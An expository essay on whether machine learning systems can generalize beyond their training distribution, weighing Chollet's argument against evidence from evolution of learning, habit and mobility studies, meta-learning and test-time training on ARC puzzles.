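A network's internal description of an image uses far fewer numbers than the image itself, but even 30 of those numbers are enough to put almost all new images outside the hull of the training images. Balestriero and colleagues tested a trained network that describes each image with 512 numbers. When they used only ten of the 512, 90% of ImageNet test photographs lay inside the hull of the training photographs. With 20 it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%.

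New images can still count as extrapolations even if natural images vary in only a few underlying ways and so occupy a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible images. A circle, for example, has only one underlying variable, the angle. If we mark some points on it and join them up into a polygon, a new point on the circle between two neighbouring marks lies outside the polygon. It is an extrapolation by the definition, although in the ordinary sense it lies between its neighbours.

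The test photographs in these experiments are ordinary held-out photographs that are in distribution but outside the hull, so a model can extrapolate in this sense without leaving the training distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even under the i.i.d. assumption.

People who say that networks only interpolate may mean that they work only near their training cases, which could still be true. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds that test images lie outside the convex hull of the training images even when 64 numbers describe each image, but calls the extent of the extrapolation "significant yet limited". This claim needs a measure of nearness that predicts where networks fail, and the convex hull does not provide one. Balestriero and colleagues themselves call for better definitions.

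### New combinations and new dimensions

Many new cases combine familiar parts. Suppose photographs of cars vary by 1,000 models, 20 colours, 10 camera angles, 10 kinds of weather and 5 kinds of light. That makes 1,045 parts but 10 million combinations. A million training photographs can show each model about 1,000 times but cover at most a tenth of the combinations. If all combinations are equally likely, at least 90% of later photographs will show a combination missing from the training set, even though the distribution is fixed.

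Learning the parts separately is harmless if they do not interact. A car's name depends on its shape, so a classifier that has learned shapes separately from colours can name a pink Punto the first time it is shown one. But drugs can interact. If drug A lowers blood pressure by 10 points and drug B by 15, adding the effects predicts a drop of 25 points for a patient who takes both. If the drugs interact, that prediction is wrong, and data on patients who take only one of them cannot reveal the error, however many patients are included.

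*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's idea and suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model combine their features in new ways.

A harder problem arises when something never varied in the training data at all. If every patient in the drug trials was 40 years old, the results contain no comparison between ages, and a doctor still has to decide what to give a patient of 70. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, calls this kind of prediction **hyperpolation**. His definition uses weighted sums of the training cases, with weights that add up to 1 but may be negative:

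- In interpolation, the new case is such a sum with no negative weights.
- In extrapolation, it is such a sum, but only with some negative weights.
- In hyperpolation, no choice of weights produces it.

The patient on both drugs is a case of extrapolation, because "both" equals "A only" plus "B only" minus "neither", with weights of 1, 1 and −1. The 70-year-old patient is a case of hyperpolation, because any weighted sum of 40-year-old patients has an age of 40 when the weights add up to 1.

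It may seem impossible to say anything useful about a direction in which there are no data. Ord's example to the contrary is a wavy curve with the formula

f(x) = cos( √(x² + 400) )

Suppose these are the heights of the water along a straight line across a pool. The 400 in the formula is 20². If we replace it with y², the formula becomes cos( √(x² + y²) ), which describes a circular ripple centred 20 units from the line. This gives a height for every point on the pool. The height at the centre is 1, although it is only 0.41 at the nearest point on the line.

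The answer isn't guaranteed, because the centre could lie on either side of the line and infinitely many other surfaces contain the same curve. Ord replies that interpolation also has infinitely many solutions, and that in both cases a preference for simplicity helps us choose. Hyperpolation works here because the whole ripple is simpler than the slice.

Ord thinks that machine learning models are generally poor at hyperpolation, but he gives an exception. Some systems turn a single photograph into a short film, which means predicting what happens along a dimension, time, in which the photograph has no extent. They can do this because they were trained on pictures paired with the films that followed. Time is a new dimension relative to any one photograph, but the training examples already include it, so continuing another photograph is an ordinary new case for the system. Training can therefore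 turn hyperpolation into ordinary generalization if the examples show how to go beyond what is given.

### "Out of distribution" for a language model

For a classifier with a known training set, one can at least try to check whether a case is out of distribution. Companies rarely disclose everything their language models were trained on, and they train them in several stages with different data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, therefore define the term separately for each stage. Pre-training uses general text, supervised fine-tuning uses instructions paired with good responses, and later training often uses people's preferences between responses. Let p_k be the distribution of the data at stage k, and τ_k a threshold. One version of their definition is:

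x is out of distribution for stage k if p_k(x) < τ_k

An input is out of distribution for the model as a whole if it is unlike the training data from some stage that matters for the task. For example, a programming request in a strange format may resemble plenty of pre-training text but nothing in the fine-tuning data. If the model handles the request badly, it may have the knowledge but fail to follow the instruction. In that case, training it on more general text would be the wrong remedy.

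This is clearer than referring to a single training distribution, but it is hard to apply. Outsiders often have no representative sample of the pre-training data, as Wang and colleagues point out, so they can't estimate p_k. They also have to choose the threshold and decide which stages matter. And nearly every long text has a tiny probability, just as any particular long run of coin flips does, so "unlikely" has to refer to kinds of text, which raises the diarist's problem of deciding what counts as the same kind.

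Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, got round this by training a small language model from scratch on simple stories without spelling mistakes, so misspelt words were certain to be out of distribution for it. They also gave commercial models a standard multiple-choice exam with misspellings in the questions. When 5% of the words were misspelt, the score fell from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small OpenAI model, and from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini.

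Suresh and colleagues describe these misspellings as out of distribution too, which is much less certain. Text from the web is full of spelling mistakes, though exam questions may contain few. A misspelling can also remove information that anyone would need to answer the question. We therefore can't tell how much of the drop in scores comes from unfamiliarity.

To test the first step of Chollet's argument, that models are reliable only in distribution, researchers have to establish which inputs are unfamiliar before they see the results. They can do this by controlling the training data or by using material that did not exist when training ended. If they instead call an input out of distribution because the model failed on it, the claim becomes true by definition. No success could then count against it, because they could always suppose that something similar was in the training data.

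### Telling the kinds of novelty apart

For most purposes, asking what is new about a case is more useful than asking whether it is out of distribution. One can check whether the old answers are still right and, if they are, whether the training data contained all the parts of the new case.

| What is new | Example | Are the old answers still right? | What a system needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A case | A Punto photographed from an unfamiliar angle | Yes | A rule that carries over to it |
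| A combination | A pink Punto in snow, when the pink cars and snowy scenes in training never included a Punto | Yes | Knowledge of the parts, and of any interaction between them |
| The rule | The Grande Punto becomes a separate car in the company's list | No | Information about the new rule |

A fixed distribution can produce new cases, including new combinations, but it cannot produce a changed rule. New cases in the diary therefore do not support Chollet's claim that life has no fixed distribution. To support it, the woman would need to find that answers that used to be right are now wrong, or that the mix of situations has permanently changed.

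Whether a system faces a new case or a changed rule also depends on its input. If a model finished training before an election, the question "Who is the prime minister?" may now have a different answer, which is a changed rule. If the user includes today's newspaper with the question, the two together are a new case, but the model can still answer by the same rule as before, which is to find the name in the text.

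## Whether life is stationary enough

Nobody in this debate denies that governments, tax rates and street plans change. But the second and third steps of Chollet's argument hold only if such changes are frequent or important enough that a system trained on the past would fail at ordinary life.

In his interview with Patel, Chollet compared life to a strategy game on a partly hidden map. The player has never seen some areas and knows others only as they were on an earlier visit. With a complete and current map, the player could memorise the best route between any two points and would need no intelligence to get around. The unseen areas correspond to new cases, and the outdated areas correspond to changed rules.

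### The programmer's day

To make the argument concrete, Patel asked when in her workday a programmer at Google has to do something that no stored template could supply.

Chollet extended the point beyond programmers, using Patel's day as an example. Patel had never been in that room or interviewed him before, and Chollet argued that a language model placed in a robot could not have done what Patel did that day.

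This example is weaker than it sounds, because Patel had been in many rooms and interviewed many people, so the afternoon was a new combination of familiar parts. Chollet's other example comes closer to a changed rule. He said that a self-driving car trained in the San Francisco Bay Area would fail in London, where people drive on the left. But the correct lane varies by place, not over time, and a developer could train the car in both countries and tell it which one it is in. The example shows that the training data were too narrow for London, but it doesn't rule out a fixed distribution that covers both cities.

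Patel then asked when the programmer's boss would notice that the new employee was a language model. "Probably on the first day," Chollet replied. He argued that if models could write software for problems they had never seen, nobody would need software engineers, and he predicted that there would be more engineers in five years. The number of engineers is a poor test of his claim because it also depends on how much software people want, and on who checks the code and takes the blame when it fails. If code becomes cheaper, companies may order more of it and hire more people to look after it, even if a model can write nearly all of it.

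Patel also asked why any of this should matter, since a model sees so much in training that what is new to a person may be familiar to the model. He imagined companies recording the screens of everyone who works remotely, training a model on the recordings and replacing the workers, and asked whether that would still be memorisation. Chollet said it would, and conceded that "with memorization you can automate almost anything as long as it's a static distribution". When Patel asked whether most jobs are static in this sense, Chollet said that potentially many are. But he added that automation is not intelligence, which is needed as soon as one has to deal with change, novelty and uncertainty.

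Trained systems could do most paid work if that work is static enough, but whether they would be intelligent in Chollet's sense depends on how they would cope if it stopped being static. An employer may care only about whether they can do the work, and Chollet's conclusion could be true even if such systems did most office jobs. The concession does make his third step harder to defend, because if most of life were static, a system without his kind of intelligence would be reliable in most of it. He therefore needs the part of life that isn't static to be large or important.

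Chollet did not establish this in the interview. Patel complained that whenever a model handles something new, Chollet calls it interpolation. Chollet answered that interpolation cannot deal with every kind of novelty, because if it could, language models would already be generally intelligent. He assumed that they are not, and gave no independent measure of how much novelty life contains. His argument from evolution does offer independent evidence.

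### What evolution says about change

Chollet argued that if our ancestors' environment had been static and predictable, evolution would have found the perfect behaviour and encoded it in our genes. He thinks this is roughly what happened to many insects, which respond to each stimulus with a built-in program and never need to learn. Humans are born knowing very little and learn efficiently. He concluded that human life has no fixed distribution, and that if it had one, "we would not need intelligence at all".

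In 1991 the behavioural ecologist David Stephens published a model of when learning is worth having, which separates change between generations from change within one animal's life. To see why the difference matters, suppose a bee makes 100 trips to blue or yellow flowers, and only one colour has nectar. A bee with an innate preference for blue always visits blue flowers. A bee that learns makes five of her first ten trips to each colour, then visits only the colour that had nectar.

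| Which colour has nectar | Innate bee's successful trips | Learning bee's successful trips |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, in every generation | 100 | 95 |
| Either colour at random in each generation, then fixed for life | 50 on average | 95 |
| Either colour at random on every trip | 50 on average | 50 on average |

In the first world, learning wastes five trips. In the last, experience is useless, so a bee would be worse off if it spent any resources on a brain that can learn. Learning is worthwhile only in the middle world, where conditions differ between generations but stay the same within a bee's life.

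This supports part of Chollet's argument, because no built-in colour preference does well in the middle world. But his conclusion about distributions doesn't follow. The odds in the middle world never change, since each generation has an even chance of blue or yellow. Each life is like one coin drawn from the bag of bent coins. The distribution over lives is therefore fixed, and the best behaviour for it is to learn, so evolution encodes a learning procedure in the genes.

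The human ability to learn also suggests that much of what people learn stays true long enough to be worth the effort. If everything changed as fast as in the last row of the table, that ability would not have evolved.

A later version of the theory replaces the two kinds of change with two numbers. The **fixity** of the best action, f, is how often the same action turns out to be best. The **reliability** of experience, r, is how often experience points to the best action. An animal that always takes the usual best action is right with probability f, and one that follows its experience is right with probability r. If learning costs nothing, it pays when

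r > f

If blue is the right colour 70% of the time, experience is worth following if it points the right way 95% of the time, but not if it does so only 60% of the time. Dunlap and Stephens (2016), in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*, add that one should also count what the animal could have gained in the time it spent learning.

Direct tests are few. As late as 2009, Dunlap and Stephens wrote in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* that there were "few hard facts about how learning evolves". The same year, Dunlap-Lehtilä reported an experiment with fruit flies in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, a thesis that Stephens supervised. She bred the flies for 30 generations in environments that differed in how fixed the best action was and how reliable experience was. As the theory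 predicts, the combination of the two, rather than either alone, determined where learning evolved.

In a second experiment, smells were the more reliable guide in some environments and colours in others. After 40 generations, flies learned better about whichever had been more reliable in their environment. *Experimental evolution of prepared learning* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2014) describes the two groups as prepared to learn from different experiences. Their ability to learn had adapted to which guide was more reliable, and that had stayed the same for far longer than any fly lives.

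### Learning where nothing changes

*The effect of learning on experimental evolution of resource preference in Drosophila* (Mery and Kawecki, 2004) describes an experiment that is harder to reconcile with Chollet's view. The flies' learning improved even though the right behaviour was the same in every generation.

The flies could lay their eggs on jelly made with orange juice or pineapple juice. In some populations, the experimenters bred the next generation only from eggs on the pineapple jelly. For the first three hours, they put quinine, which flies find bitter, in the orange jelly. They then replaced both jellies with clean ones and used the eggs laid three to six hours after the quinine was removed. A fly that remembered the bitter taste would keep avoiding orange and leave more offspring. For other populations, they reversed the fruits. In the comparison populations, selection favoured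 one fruit just as consistently, but the jellies never contained quinine, so the flies had nothing to learn from.

The flies that founded these populations showed no detectable learning on this task. After 46 generations, the populations trained with quinine learned clearly better than those that were not. Yet a very simple innate rule, "always choose pineapple", would have worked perfectly for the pineapple populations throughout.

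The flies had not evolved this program. At the start, they laid about 42% of their eggs on pineapple. After 46 generations, the populations selected for pineapple and given the lesson still laid only 45 to 52% there when tested without quinine. Learning helped because it made up for some of what the innate preference lacked. Mery and Kawecki point out that this advantage would disappear if the innate preference approached 100%, but the flies' progress had slowed so much that the preference might never get that high.

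About halfway through the experiment, an insecticide accident killed 14 of the 39 remaining lines of flies. Nobody could explain why the pineapple flies learned to avoid pineapple more readily than they learned to avoid orange. The experiment also lasted only 46 generations, which is very few in evolutionary terms. Still, the result rules out the simplest form of Chollet's inference. An animal may learn because its world changes, because its world differs from its neighbours', or because evolution hasn't yet produced the right instinct.

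His contrast with insects is also less sharp than he made it. *Drosophila rely on learning while foraging under semi-natural conditions* reports a greenhouse experiment in which flies that had eaten good apple-flavoured food and bad orange-flavoured food were more attracted to the smell of apple than flies with the opposite experience. The Future Learning Collective notes that bees, with fewer than a million neurons, learn which colours and shapes of flower are rewarding. Human learning is far more powerful, but the difference is one of degree, and it needs a better explanation than that only people live in a changing world.

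The review *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019) finds a consensus that the timescale and predictability of change are crucial, but also that models differ widely in what they mean by "change". People debating AI also use the word in different ways. An AI model whose weights stay fixed for a year is like the innate bee if its response to every situation is settled in advance. If it can work out the right colour from what it has just seen, it is more like the learning bee, even though its weights do not change.

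### How regular a day is

Evolution is evidence only that some regularities last long enough to learn. Psychologists have tried to measure how much of a modern day is regular by asking people what they are doing and how automatic it feels.

In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) prompted 105 people in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week to report what they were doing. Habit can start an action, as when someone sits down on the train and takes out her phone without deciding to, or help carry it out, as when someone decides to drive to a friend's house and then changes gear without thinking. Habit started 65% of the reported actions and helped carry out 88%. Most of the actions, 76%, also matched what people intended.

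In a 2002 diary study, Wendy Wood and colleagues counted how often people did the same thing in the same place. By that stricter measure, a little under half of daily behaviour was habitual. The two results are compatible because an action can feel automatic in a place where a person rarely does it.

Self-reports are an unreliable way to measure what people do without thinking. *A Systematic Review Examining the Relationship Between Habit and Physical Activity Behavior* criticises the most common habit questionnaires for this, and for neglecting the situations that trigger habits. People may well underrate their habits. One study in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* (Mazar and Wood, 2022) followed the coffee drinking of 112 American students, who tended to explain it by how they felt and overlook the part that habit played.

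Even a perfect measure of habit would leave out how people handle surprises within a routine. An experienced driver's whole trip to work counts as habitual, even on a day when the driver brakes for a child who runs into the road. The driver would report "driving, automatic" that day, as on any other.

Location records avoid the problem of self-report. *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song et al., 2010) analysed three months of mobile phone records from 45,000 people. Each call showed which phone tower the caller was near, and a tower served about three square kilometres on average. The researchers asked how well anyone could predict a person's location in the next hour from their past movements.

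They first measured each person's uncertainty, or **entropy**, S, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip, and choosing evenly among 64 places gives six bits. For a typical person the real figure was only 0.8 bits, equivalent to choosing evenly among 1.74 places. A result called Fano's inequality turns this into a ceiling on accuracy. If Π is the highest possible share of correct predictions and the person moves among N places, then

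S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) × log₂(N − 1)

The first term, H(Π), is the uncertainty about whether the best guess is right. The second is the probability that the guess is wrong, multiplied by the most uncertainty that can then remain about the true place. With 64 places and Π = 0.93, the terms are about 0.37 and 0.42, which sum to roughly the observed 0.8 bits. So no method could correctly predict this person's location in more than about 93% of hours.

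The upper limit on prediction accuracy was close to 93% for nearly everyone, including people who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres. People often mistake this limit for an accuracy that somebody achieved. Simply guessing the place where the person was most often found at that hour of the week matched the records about 70% of the time. Accuracy was highest at night, at about 90%, and lowest around lunch and at the end of the working day.

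The 93% figure also depends heavily on estimation. The phone records typically lacked a location for 70% of the hours, so Song and colleagues had to estimate what the entropy would have been with complete records. They checked their method on 100 people whose location was known every hour. They also included only people who used their phones often and visited more than two places.

Where a person will go next is much harder to predict than where they will be in the next hour. Cuttone and Lehmann (2018), in *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility*, found that 20 to 25% of people's moves took them somewhere new, and that they visited about 70% of their places only once. A person can explore this often and still be predictable from hour to hour. Someone who moves four times a day, once to a new place, arrives somewhere new in only one of the day's 24 hours. For most of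 the other hours, the correct prediction is that she will stay where she is.

The ceiling also applies only to predictions one step ahead, and *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility* warns against confusing it with how far into the future one can predict. A three-month record contains few new jobs, divorces or moves to another country, and the calculation assumes that the whole record follows one pattern, so a high figure is no evidence that the pattern will last. Movement is a good measure of how regular people's surroundings are, but it is a poor measure of how much intelligence they need there, since knowing that a surgeon will be at the hospital at ten on Tuesday doesn't help anyone perform the operation.

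### Rare events that matter most

Habit and movement studies count every moment equally, but some moments matter much more than others. The Future Learning Collective argues that the most important problems in evolution, such as escaping death, choosing a mate and raising young, tend to be new to the individual, improbable and highly consequential, with little information to go on. The essayist Nassim Taleb popularized a related argument in *The Black Swan* (2007). In one of his examples, a farmer feeds a turkey every day for a thousand days, and the turkey's confidence in the farmer is highest just before he kills it.

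A rare event can dominate a system's risk if mistakes in it do enough harm. Suppose a program advises nurses on 1,000 decisions, of which 999 are routine and one is an emergency. A mistake does 1 unit of harm in a routine decision and 10,000 in the emergency. If the program gets 99% of routine decisions and half of all emergencies right, its accuracy is nearly 99%, but its expected harm is about 10 units from the routine decisions and 5,000 from the emergency. Making it perfect at routine work would reduce the total by only 0.2%.

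This is the best support for Chollet's third step, because a system could be reliable for nearly all the hours of a life and still be useless or dangerous in the situations that matter. It supports his second step less well, because a fixed distribution with a long tail also produces rare disasters. The turkey, for example, had no experience of slaughter, even though the farmer had also slaughtered the previous year's birds.

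The Future Learning Collective's examples also involve events that are rare for one learner but common in a larger pool of experience. A first child is new to its parents, but all their ancestors brought up a child or had help doing so. Evolution has therefore had an immense number of cases to work with, and the parents can ask other parents for advice. The group also mentions a self-driving car whose vision system, trained in cities, failed to recognise a lorry crossing a country road. The failure was fatal, though the sight would have been ordinary to a farmer. Language models learn from a very large pool of experience, so, as Patel points out, something can be new to a person without being new to the model.

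A larger pool does not help with events that are new to everybody, or with events whose consequences depend on details that nobody recorded. People don't have a good record with these events either, and Taleb himself complains that human experts fail to foresee them. If general intelligence requires handling such events reliably, it is doubtful that humans have it, so a fair version of the third step should require only that a machine do about as well as people.

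### When the system changes the work

Patel's plan to record every remote worker's screen has a problem that neither man raised. The recordings would show people working with human colleagues, for human customers and against human competitors, but much of that would no longer be true once a model had replaced all the remote workers. This would be performative prediction on the scale of an economy, because deploying the model would change the conditions it was trained to predict.

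Automation would make some jobs less regular. When a fraud detector trained on last year's frauds blocks the old tricks, criminals look for new ones. If a coding assistant takes over the routine tasks, the remaining programmers spend their time on the unusual ones. An assistant trained on the old mix of work would then have learned least about the tasks they most need help with.

People also rearrange the world to make it easier for machines. Shops put barcodes on their goods so that machines don't have to recognise them by sight, and companies replace letters with online forms that a program can read. A business that saves money by automating often has good reason to remove the exceptions that its software can't handle. Automation can therefore make work more stationary as well as less, and which effect is larger will differ from job to job. Patel's scenario requires the first effect to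 be larger in nearly all jobs at once.

### People widen their range in small steps

Chollet sees people as constantly dealing with things in daily life that they were not prepared for. Patel, however, argued several times that people rarely go far beyond their own experience, and extend it a little at a time. Children spend years drilling arithmetic, then algebra, then calculus, and nobody expects a baby to know mathematics after being shown the axioms of set theory. Patel suggested that even scientists mostly try slightly different combinations of existing ideas.

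Chollet granted much of this. He said that most of what people learn in school is memorisation, that chess at the highest level is too, and that human thinking always mixes remembered patterns with real reasoning. He differed in holding that people can also put together a new method on the spot when no old one fits.

People do badly when a familiar rule changes suddenly. Many London crossings have "look right" painted on the road for visitors who are used to looking left. These visitors are generally intelligent and know that the British drive on the left, but they are still unreliable at crossing the street for a day or two. Unlike a system that has stopped learning, they improve with every crossing.

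That difference matters most over many steps. Suppose that each year a randomly chosen tenth of what an engineer needs to know becomes obsolete and something new replaces it. If she keeps learning, 90% of what she needs each January is already familiar. After ten years, a colleague who stopped learning at the start would know only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of what the job requires.

If people only ever move in small steps, Chollet is wrong to describe ordinary life as a series of leaps. His conclusion about systems that stop learning still holds, because enough small steps will also make such a system fail. Small steps are much easier to imitate than leaps, however. A developer who retrains a model every year on recent data gives it a step of about the same size as the engineer's, though the engineer can use what she learns within a day, while the model may have to wait months for its next retraining.

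### Time span, description and the cost of error

Life is stationary enough for some systems but not others, depending partly on how long they have to work without new training. A program that helps people fill in last year's tax returns uses rules that parliament has already fixed, so the past is an excellent guide for one season. If the program were left unchanged for ten years, it would apply the wrong rates and miss allowances introduced after its training. Chollet's second step is therefore true over ten years, though nearly false over a single season.

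The answer also depends on how one describes the cases. The rules of chess have hardly changed in more than a century, yet most games between good players soon reach a position that neither has seen before. Chess is therefore static when described by its rules, but new in almost every game when described by its positions. A player who had only memorised positions would be lost within twenty moves or so, while one who had learned what makes a position strong could carry on. Whether new situations will be familiar to a system depends on which of these descriptions it has learned.

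The same amount of novelty can matter a little or a lot, depending on how much harm a mistake does. If a recommendation program misjudges one unusual film in a thousand, the viewer turns it off and picks another. But when one patient in a thousand reacts to an anaesthetic in a way that is new to the monitoring program, somebody has to recognise the problem within minutes, and the 999 uneventful operations before it don't help that patient.

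## How general systems handle unfamiliar tasks

When a patient reacts to an anaesthetic in a way that is new to the monitoring program, the program has to respond before it can be retrained. Either its training covered something similar enough, or it has to get the missing information from the case itself or from an outside source. Developers of general systems use all three approaches. Each allows something to vary that the i.i.d. assumption holds fixed, but depends on something else staying the same.

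### Broader training data

The simplest method is to train on a wider variety of cases, so that fewer later ones are unfamiliar. The developer adds data, trains the model on the larger mix as usual and then freezes its weights.

A larger mix can contain conflicting rules. Suppose half of the car company's customers list the Grande Punto separately and half do not, and the company trains one classifier on both groups' labels. Whichever name the classifier gives a Grande Punto, it is wrong for half the customers. If 6% of the photographs show a Grande Punto, this conflict causes a 3% error rate, which more data cannot reduce. If the company adds the customer's name to the input, this error can fall to zero. Broad training can therefore handle a change of rule, provided the new rule was already in the training data and the input shows which rule applies.

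In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet objects that networks cope only with the kinds of variation their developers anticipated. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that 10 kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, which is the right answer to a well-known trick question about one kilo of each. Its developers patched the error, and Chollet compares such repairs to whack-a-mole. The example is old and doesn't show how today's models handle altered riddles, but developers can patch a failure only after somebody notices it.

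Wang and colleagues accept that larger models handle many unfamiliar inputs better. They say the returns diminish where it matters most, but give no figures for this. They add that no amount of training supplies facts from after the training ended.

### Learning across tasks

Given a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task, a language model can often continue the pattern, even though its weights do not change. Researchers call this **in-context learning**. One explanation is that text from a huge number of sources amounts to a huge number of small tasks, so training on it teaches the model a way to learn new tasks as well as facts. Learning such a method from many tasks is called **meta-learning**.

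Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, study this with coins, because anyone can work out the best possible forecasts for them. They train a small network by repeating four steps:

1. Clear the network's memory.
2. Pick a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%.
3. Toss it 100 times.
4. Adjust the weights to improve the network's forecast of each toss from the tosses before it.

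After 256,000 such sequences, the weights stay fixed. The input is now a record of tosses from a new coin, and the output is the probability that the next toss will be heads. The best possible forecast is:

(heads + 1) / (tosses + 2)

The coin's bias can be treated as a random point between 0 and 1, and each toss as another random point that counts as heads if it falls below the bias. After ten tosses there are 11 points, with 12 gaps where the next one could land. All the points come independently from the same distribution, so the next one is equally likely to land in any gap. If eight tosses were heads, eight points and nine gaps lie below the bias, so the chance of another head is 9/12, or 0.75. A network that has learned this rule can apply it to a coin whose bias never came up in training.

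*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) found that networks trained across tasks behave much like the best possible learner, and that the two compute similarly enough for one to approximately simulate the other. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports an experiment with tasks from two families. After three or four examples, the network predicted about as well as a method that was given the correct family from the start.

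The formula fails on a coin that strictly alternates, starting with heads, because it uses only the number of heads, not their order. After an even number of tosses it gives heads a 50% chance, and after an odd number it gives heads more than 50%, although the next toss is always tails. Someone who bet on its forecasts and broke ties at random would be right only a quarter of the time.

A developer can fix this by adding alternating coins to the training data. If they make up 1% of the sequences, the best forecaster will assign a 93% probability to the coin being an alternating one after ten alternating tosses, and a 97% probability to the next toss continuing the pattern. The probabilities are this high because an ordinary coin of unknown bias produces those exact ten tosses only once in 2,772 attempts, while an alternating coin produces them half the time.

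The i.i.d. assumption now applies to tasks instead of individual cases. If each task is to predict one coin's tosses, the tosses may depend on each other and the coins may behave differently from each other, but new coins must come from the same collection as the training coins. That collection can include sources that change over time. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) reports that neural networks came close to the best possible forecasts for such sources, but it gives no formal guarantees for sources unlike those in training.

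Examples in the input can't always make up for a mismatch. The bag described earlier holds two bent coins, which land heads 80% and 20% of the time. After five heads and five tails from one of them, another head raises the chance of heads on the next toss to 68%, because the coin must be one of the two. The formula gives only 7/13, or 54%. Genewein and colleagues show that no run of extra tosses, placed before the real ones, can make a forecaster trained on all biases optimal for this bag. Extra tosses narrow its estimate around a single bias, but the best forecast has to allow for both of the bag's biases.

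Feeding the network specially tuned numbers that no sequence of tosses could produce improved its forecasts but did not close the gap. Retraining the weights closed the gap but permanently altered a network that had worked well for ordinary coins.

Chollet argues that in-context learning is only the retrieval of small programs memorised during training. This fairly describes the coin example, since training fixed the formula in advance. But the stored program is itself a way of learning, and it works on coins that were not in the training data. The dispute is therefore about the range of tasks the stored methods cover. Genewein and colleagues concede that it may be hard to say what would count as substantially new for a large language model.

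### Training on the task at hand

Chollet was more impressed by **test-time adaptation**, in which a system changes its weights to suit the task it is working on. He told Patel that this was the critical ingredient in the researcher Jack Cole's ARC entries.

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where the same transformation turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to apply it to another grid. Cole and Osman (2025), in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, describe how to make training data from the puzzle itself:

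1. Hide the second grid of one pair and keep the other pairs as examples, which gives a smaller puzzle with a known answer.
2. Make variants by rotating or reflecting the whole puzzle, swapping its colours and reordering the examples.
3. Train the model briefly on these variants.
4. Solve the real puzzle in several orientations, turn the answers back and choose the most common one.

Three pairs give three smaller puzzles. Each puzzle has eight orientations and 3.6 million ways of permuting its ten colours, which makes about 87 million variants in total. The model needs only a small sample of them.

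On ARC's hidden test puzzles, Cole and Osman's main model scored 5% on its own, 13% with the voting in step 4, and 39% with the extra training as well. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues found a similar gain in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) and tested which parts of the method produced it. Without the rotated and recoloured variants, their model solved 55% fewer puzzles. It solved 24% fewer when they trained one set of weight changes for all the puzzles instead of a separate set for each. On a collection of language tasks, however, the shared set worked better, perhaps because those tasks have more in common.

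Chollet's reservation about Cole's results was that the model had first practised on millions of generated puzzles, while a five-year-old can solve many ARC puzzles without any practice. Cole and Osman agree that practice is still needed for the best scores. Without adaptation, a larger model with about a tenth of the practice scored 10%, compared with 5% for their main model, but with adaptation the larger model reached only 26%. They argue that practice teaches a model general tendencies, such as preferring simple transformations and checking a guess against every example pair.

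Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, tested how much a network's success on ARC puzzles depends on practice with other puzzles. They trained a network from random weights on each puzzle alone, and it solved 35.5% of 400 public puzzles. Practice on other puzzles raised its best score only to 40.0%. Practice helped a second network design far more, raising its best score from 19.6% to 37.5%. These are single runs, but the gap between the two designs is large. Practice on similar puzzles is therefore not always essential, though the people who designed the network and chose the variants also built some knowledge of such puzzles into the system.

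In the most thorough setting, this training took 20 to 30 minutes per puzzle on a data-centre processor. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) reports 51 seconds on a consumer graphics card for a language model already trained on similar puzzles.

Test-time adaptation allows the rule to change completely from one puzzle to the next, but within a puzzle the examples and the test grid must follow the same rule. It also needs examples with known answers, which the monitoring program will not have the first time a patient reacts in a new way. The system also keeps nothing from one puzzle to the next. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the contest's technical report, describes the method as making a different variant of the model for each task. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck reset their model after every puzzle, so it starts the four-hundredth with the same weights as the first.

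### Reasoning, retrieval and tools

A system can also do more computation on each case without changing its weights. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps and uses each one as input to the next. This can turn an unfamiliar problem into a series of familiar ones, but errors accumulate. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by hand takes 400 single-digit products. If each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, all 400 will be right only about 67% of the time.

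Checking helps if the system can recognise a wrong result and try again. With a reliable check and three attempts, the success rate rises to 96%, provided the mistakes in different attempts are independent. If the mistakes come from a wrong rule in the weights, the system may repeat them every time, a problem it can avoid by using a calculator.

Search takes this further by generating many candidate answers and keeping those that pass a check. For an ARC puzzle, a candidate can be a short program, which the system checks by running it on the example pairs. Cole and Osman acknowledge this advantage, but in their early trials the model did better when it produced the grid directly, because correct programs are harder to write. A program that passes the check may still be wrong because, as with "green" and "grue", two programs can give the same output on every example but different outputs on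 the next grid.

Wang and colleagues argue that some inputs require something from outside the model. For a set Θ of possible weight settings, they define the inputs within reach as:

R(Θ) = { x : some θ in Θ gives E[ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) ] ≤ ε }

Here f_θ is the model with weights θ, and ε is the largest acceptable loss. The **parameter coverage ceiling** is this set when Θ contains every setting of the weights that a practical adjustment could reach. They claim that two kinds of input fall outside it. One kind needs information, such as a private document or yesterday's news, that is in neither the weights nor the data available at the time of use. The other needs more exact calculation than a feasible network can perform.

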